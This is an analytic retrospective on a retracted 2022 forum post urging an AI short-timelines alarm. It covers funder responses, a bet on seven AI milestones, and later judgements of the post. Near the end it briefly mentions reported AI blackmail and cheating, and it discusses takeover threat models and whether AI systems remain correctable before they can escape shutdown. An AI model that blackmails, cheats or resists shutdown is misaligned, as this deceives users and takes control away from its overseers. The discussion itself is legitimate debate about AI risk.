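No funder or organisation is known to have cited the post as a reason for a decision. In May 2024 the copy of *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, listed 12 links from other forum posts and comments, including the bet offer. None came from a funder's announcement. Two came from copies of *AGI rising*, a May 2023 essay about growing public awareness and what to do next, so the post reached a few people who were thinking about advocacy. It could also have influenced people who never cited it, since a post that its own author had called rash would have been awkward to cite.

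The post probably did not prompt Karnofsky's leave of absence from Open Philanthropy, because preparation for the leave had already begun. Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues had discussed running the organisation without him since 2018, and had been preparing for this particular step for over a year. In the comments under *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, one of the four people who set the organisation's overall budget, evidently Moskovitz, said it was spending too little on existential risk, because the Future Fund no longer existed and his own AI timelines had shortened over about five years.

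ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the most likely explanation for the open letters and much of the government activity in 2023. Berger wrote that the surge of public interest had surprised his organisation, although the technology had not. The funder explains its 2025 and 2026 spending mostly by later progress in AI. Oehlsen mentions AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and her own daily use of AI. Berger had spent most of his career at the funder on global health and had kept half-expecting AI progress to slow. In March 2026 he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had.

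Some staff changed their minds earlier. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She and Not Relevant had seen the same new models that year, so her revision could easily make the post look more influential than it was.

### What an alarm in April 2022 could have added

An earlier start would have given people more time to prepare. Berger says grants going back to 2015 meant that experts were ready when politicians took an interest in 2023. In 2019 his organisation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 people at a time. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work in the field. Oehlsen makes the general point that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money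 today is worth more to them than money in two years.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes the harsher charge that Open Philanthropy's mistaken long timelines controlled where the money went and crowded out better views. Its main evidence is Cotra's 2020 estimate, which put the median date for AGI 30 years away. The charge is somewhat unfair to Karnofsky, who in 2016 had already put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. But a funder can hold a reasonable probability and still fail to act on it, and Berger's admission about slow spending suggests something like this happened.

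It is less clear that more money would have achieved much in 2022. A researcher who knew members of the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind said in the thread that those teams lacked talented people more than money. Berger reports that a lack of useful research directions was also a main obstacle to technical safety work until around early 2025, when better models had made experiments more informative.

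A public campaign was riskier. Marginal Revolution compared the problem to a pandemic, which is easiest to stop early, when car accidents still kill more people each day and a lockdown looks absurd. In April 2022 campaigners could have pointed to PaLM and DALL-E 2, but most people could not try either, and the typical AI researcher still thought human-level AI was decades away. An early campaign might have prepared some people to change their minds when ChatGPT appeared. It might also have led them to associate the argument with people who panic over a week of impressive announcements.

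The campaign would also have met the FTX scandal after seven months. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was one of EA's best-known supporters, and his Future Fund would have been an obvious source of money for the campaign. *RobBensinger’s Shortform* reproduces a conversation in which an anonymous person said in December that everyone was reluctant to say anything publicly. Opponents of compute restrictions could have cited the scandal as a reason not to trust EA's judgement about the end of the world.

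But waiting did not prevent a backlash. One commenter had warned that if EA held back, protesters from the general public would start campaigning first, and AI researchers would come to see AI safety as a cause of the other political party. A reader who returned to the thread three years later thought EA would have been better off using its influence for advocacy immediately. Berger says debates over AI safety became polarised in 2024 anyway. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, Senate forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation, and an organised lobby against regulation appeared. He wonders whether safety advocates overstepped, since the first version of the Californian bill seems to have mobilised some influential opponents.

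His account is relevant to the post's confident remark about crying wolf. After the 2023 letters, some people in the field worried that the warnings would look silly by 2028 if no catastrophe had come. Others answered that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the danger had been imaginary. AI has kept doing impressive things so far, but the backlash came anyway, without any failed prediction. Berger attributes some of it to the growing economic stakes and the lack of large public harms. Earlier campaigners would have had even less harm to point to.

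The last danger was that an alarm would speed up AI development. A commenter feared that people would believe the exciting claim that AI could soon transform civilisation and ignore the warning about how hard it is to control. Governments might then try to build it before their enemies did. Not Relevant agreed this was a risk, but replied that the sharpest AI researchers already knew how powerful the technology could become, so it made sense to tell them about the control problem.

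The author then added in brackets that it was "undoubtedly the better choice" to act on one's timelines privately without talking about them in public. This is odd to find under a call for a fire alarm, and it is better advice than the post's. Open Philanthropy could have set up Zabel's team in 2022 at little cost, without risking anyone's credibility if the forecast proved wrong.

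## The bet against the post and the verdicts of later writers

The day after the post appeared, two AI forecasters, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, offered to bet up to $1,000 that its view of timelines was wrong. They worried that EA's leaders might try "something hasty and ill-considered". The post gave no test for "extremely dangerous", so Barnett and Besiroglu chose seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them in time.

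Barnett and Besiroglu offered bets with two deadlines. For 1 January 2026 the odds were 1:1, and Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500. For 1 January 2030 the odds were 3:1 in their favour, so Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500. "Not Relevant" also offered to take the 2026 bet, but Barnett and Besiroglu listed only the bets with Tomás B. and Helm-Burger as agreed.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but he thought he very probably would. He had no interest in winning on a technicality and did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. His concession was therefore based on a forecast and doesn't show that AI had reached two milestones by then.

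### The seven milestones

Later results show that the takers would have won anyway, though by a narrower margin than such an early concession suggests.

| Milestone | By 1 January 2026 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Average score well above 80%, but doubtful for every subject | Still doubtful |
| One training run costing $1 billion at cloud prices, or using over 10<sup>30</sup> operations | Unclear | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
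| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Reached in May 2024 | Reached |
| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, solved with a single answer each | Unclear | Unclear |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Reached in July 2025 | Reached |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Not reached | Not known to be reached |
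| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown | Not known to be reached |

The bet was decided by a mathematics result. In May 2024 Google reported that a specialised version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model had scored 91.1% on the MATH benchmark, using no outside tools and picking each answer from 256 attempts. The terms allowed this method, since they required only a high average score without calculators or computer programs. But they excluded models that had seen the test questions in training, and one reader later cited evidence that some had. Another replied that the evidence came from changing the numbers in the problems, which can make them harder for people too.

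The IMO result is cleaner evidence because the questions were new. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. In 2022, a reader who worked with robots predicted that AI would reach neither mathematics milestone by 2030, while another reader expected it to reach all seven milestones by 2024.

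The MMLU milestone required a score of more than 80% on each of the test's 57 subjects. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, and one reader promptly declared the milestone passed, but Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had exceeded 80% in every subject. Errors in the test may be the remaining obstacle. Researchers who rechecked it in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so a model that knows virology well could still fall short of 80%.

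The training-run milestone could be met by using 10<sup>30</sup> operations or by spending $1 billion. The first figure is 10,000 times the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. The second was much easier to reach, but it referred to the cost of renting the hardware for a single run. When a reader suggested that a £900 million British supercomputer might settle the matter, Barnett answered that the price of the machine didn't count. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, $1 billion pays for 100,000 chips running for about 139 days. A leading company could afford that in 2026, but companies rarely publish what they spend on one model.

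APPS is hard to check because leading developers now mostly report results on newer programming tests. A reader who looked back at the bet counted every benchmark and mathematics milestone as passed. That is probably a fair judgement of what AI can do, but the bet's written terms are stricter.

The same reader thought the robot and Tesla milestones had not yet been met. The robot had to load and unload a dishwasher in ordinary conditions in less than 120% of the average human time, with problems that could break a dish occurring in fewer than 1% of tests. A video without failure rates would not count. Tesla itself had to publish an error rate that included mistakes a human driver had stepped in to correct. Its published crash rates leave those out, and another company's driverless taxis would not count however safe they were.

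### What the bet could test

A person could agree with everything in the post and still sensibly refuse the bet, and one commenter reported being in that position. To accept at 1:1, a taker needed to think it more than 50% likely that AI would reach at least two milestones, and at 3:1, more than 75% likely. The post gave a probability of only "more than 30%", for a different outcome.

Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the author should have thought them far more likely than the danger. That is reasonable, but how much more likely depends on the chance of reaching the milestones without the danger. Suppose a reader put the danger at 30% by 2030 and was sure that at least two milestones would come with it. To put the overall chance of at least two milestones at 75%, the reader would also have to give them a 64% chance if AI did not become extremely dangerous (0.30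 + 0.70 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75), a scenario about which the post made no claim.

The odds were also weaker evidence of the bettors' scepticism than many readers assumed. Barnett and Besiroglu could expect to profit from the 2030 bet if they had more than a 25% chance of winning it. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose but had taken the bet because the odds were good. Another critic argued that anyone who gave even odds on such achievements by 2026 already had short timelines.

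Barnett rejected this because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. But he also thought all seven tasks would be trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system a few steps short of one. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve math word problems.

"Not Relevant" answered that driving and handling objects require an extremely good model of the visual world, while a dangerous system might need only exceptional skill at software engineering and an understanding of the world not much better than what AI had in 2022. This argument has held up better than most of what the author wrote that week. AI agents have become very good at software and hacking, and the two milestones that involve moving through the physical world look furthest from completion. The author was less successful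 at predicting which milestones would be met. The two the author thought likely, MMLU and APPS, are still hard to settle, and the author knew little about the mathematics tests that decided the bet.

The payout was also a problem, because a person who expects a catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive after it. A critic pointed out that Helm-Burger's potential return of 33% over almost eight years was less than an index fund would probably earn. Readers suggested the method that Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan had used for a bet on doomsday, in which the sceptic pays at the start and gets the money back with a profit if the world survives. Helm-Burger did not mind the terms. He wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously, and said he was betting only on "frightening progress".

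The takers' win is good evidence against slow progress but only weak evidence for the post's main forecast. A machine can win a gold medal in mathematics without being dangerous, and these medals were not evidence of much new ability. Epoch AI found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond them. The medals mainly showed that the models had become more reliable, since each had a single submission and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

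The bet had even less to do with the advice. One critic objected that EA's leaders could believe AGI won't come before 2030 and still might have good reason to raise an alarm about a danger 15 years away. Barnett answered that he and Besiroglu had meant their post as a bet "and only a bet", and they removed the reference to EA's leadership from its title.

### How Barnett explained the loss

Barnett began to doubt his position within three months. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored just over 50% on MATH. After reading the MATH problems, he lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the probabilities at which he expected to break even on each bet.

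The main reason for the cut was that the test turned out to be easier than he had thought. Until then he had seen only examples that bloggers had picked out, and he hadn't known that many of the problems were routine exercises that needed little more than putting numbers into a formula. He had also relied on the test's makers, who described it as difficult, and on an earlier top score of 6.9%. That score came from GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, so it was weak evidence of what the best models of early 2022 could do.

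In a later retrospective, he found fault with almost every milestone. On MMLU, random guessing earns 25%, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and if that had continued, he would easily have lost the $1 billion condition. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. He had wanted the Tesla condition to mean driving as well as a person, but most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still considered a sound prediction. He was "quite shocked" at his own reasoning and surprised that so few people had taken the bet.

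One reader thought Barnett was now too hard on himself about MMLU. Experts score about 90% on it, but ordinary people average only about 35%, and GPT-3 had scored about 45%. The objection matters because Barnett's account makes the loss look mostly like a mistake in choosing tests. The tests were easier than he had thought, but AI also improved faster than he had expected, as he acknowledged when he shortened his timelines.

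Another reader argued that since Barnett had lost the bet so early, he should now accept the post's forecast of three to seven years. Barnett refused because he and the reader were talking about different events. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transforms the human condition, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the most likely date for that was around 2034, but his median was later because regulation, war or other setbacks could cause long delays. The post's "extremely dangerous" AI falls somewhere between his two events, so his revised dates don't show whether he agreed with its forecast.

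Barnett and Besiroglu have not adopted the post's view of the danger either. They later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, with Ege Erdil. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They objected that the theory makes no testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first. They also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of AI behaving badly, such as blackmail and cheating, looked like human failings rather than signs of an alien mind.

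The 2022 post had claimed that a system without an off-switch leaves no room for trial and error. In their essay, Barnett and colleagues replied that there is a wide range between a powerless machine and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer humanity. They argued that AI systems will pass through the same range, and that people will be able to find and correct problems along the way.

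OpenAI's recovery from the Hugging Face break-in fits this argument so far. But the argument holds only if the intermediate period lasts long enough and fixes found on weaker systems keep working on stronger ones. The essay's main evidence is that language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but people could switch off all of those models. A commenter also noted that a superintelligent AI with ordinary human selfishness would still be dangerous, so showing that its faults are human is little comfort.

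### Later verdicts on the post

Fewer than ten public verdicts on the post since April 2022 are easy to find. Most are a sentence or two long, and nearly all come from the same small group of forums. People who feel that events have proved an old thread right are also more likely to return to it.

Marginal Revolution, which brought the post to a wider audience that month, did not judge the forecast. It joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could shame you for "not being Bayesian enough", meaning too careless with probabilities. It then asked, but did not answer, which signals should lead people to shut AI down.

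*Reshaping the AI Industry* (Ruthenis, May 2022) listed the post among earlier work on changing how AI researchers behave, adding, "Though it's retracted, I appreciate it and the discussion it generated." This polite remark endorses neither the 30% nor the alarm. Ruthenis shared several of the post's aims, including limits on the supply of chips and a safety check before cloud companies rent out huge amounts of computing power. Unlike the post, however, Ruthenis warns that lobbying for such rules could easily produce badly aimed bans full of loopholes, and prefers small campaigns aimed at particular people, with measurable results.

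The safety researcher Evan Hubinger probably took a less favorable view of the post. In the comments on Ruthenis's essay, another reader asked him which recent LessWrong conversations he disliked, and he replied with three links. One was almost certainly to the post, because the forum's record of links to it includes a comment on that essay with the same score as his. A reader guessed that he objected to the panicky tone.

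The warmest praise came in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, when Greg Colbourn wrote in *AGI rising* that the post was "ahead of its time" and that he was sad its author had withdrawn it. He wanted a global ban, backed by the United Nations Security Council, on training models larger than GPT-4, and thought there might be only months left to arrange one. Companies have since trained much larger models without the catastrophe he feared. He may still be right about the risk, but his own deadline was so short that he is not a neutral judge of whether the 2022 alarm came too early.

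Forum users initially voted Colbourn's essay down. One critic feared "flailing", meaning rushed action that spreads bad arguments or turns AI safety into a partisan issue. The critic tentatively supported activism and government intervention, and objected only to methods likely to backfire. Colbourn answered that the industry had failed to regulate itself and asked how much worse things had to get. The dispute closely resembled the one under the original post, although the public was now paying attention and the campaigners had a specific demand.

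A 2023 commenter on the post distinguished most clearly between the alarm and the plan, calling the sentiment behind the alarm "entirely warranted" but thinking the proposed plan would not have helped. Recent progress in AI was evidently why the commenter found the alarm warranted, since the remark followed another reader's question about whether ChatGPT's new plugins had made the danger more than theoretical. The commenter did not explain what was wrong with the plan. Still, the comment suggests that a reader could become more worried about AI without becoming more supportive of the author's campaign.

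In 2025 another reader wrote that the post had been right and the pushback wrong, because people who disagreed with it had "lost their bets". Only two people are known to have lost, and they had bet on milestones that the post never mentioned. Most of the pushback was not about dates. The commenter who had asked for a plan, and those who feared hasty laws or an arms race, had made no prediction that ChatGPT or a mathematics medal could disprove.

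The comment also put ChatGPT's release a month after the retraction, but the gap was nearly eight months. It said that Anthropic already had the first version of its Claude model when the post appeared, and that the knowledge was therefore available to the community. Anthropic has said that it trained that version in the spring of 2022, which leaves open whether the model existed by 8 April. Either way, the company kept it private, so most of the people an alarm needed to persuade could not have seen it.

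A reply to the comment accepted that the change in beliefs had been correct but objected that nobody had stated "a concrete action to take". This is a little unfair to the post, which asked for restrictions on computing power and a campaign to win over AI researchers. But the post gave readers nothing they could start on right away, such as a draft rule, an organisation to run the campaign or a first group of researchers to approach.
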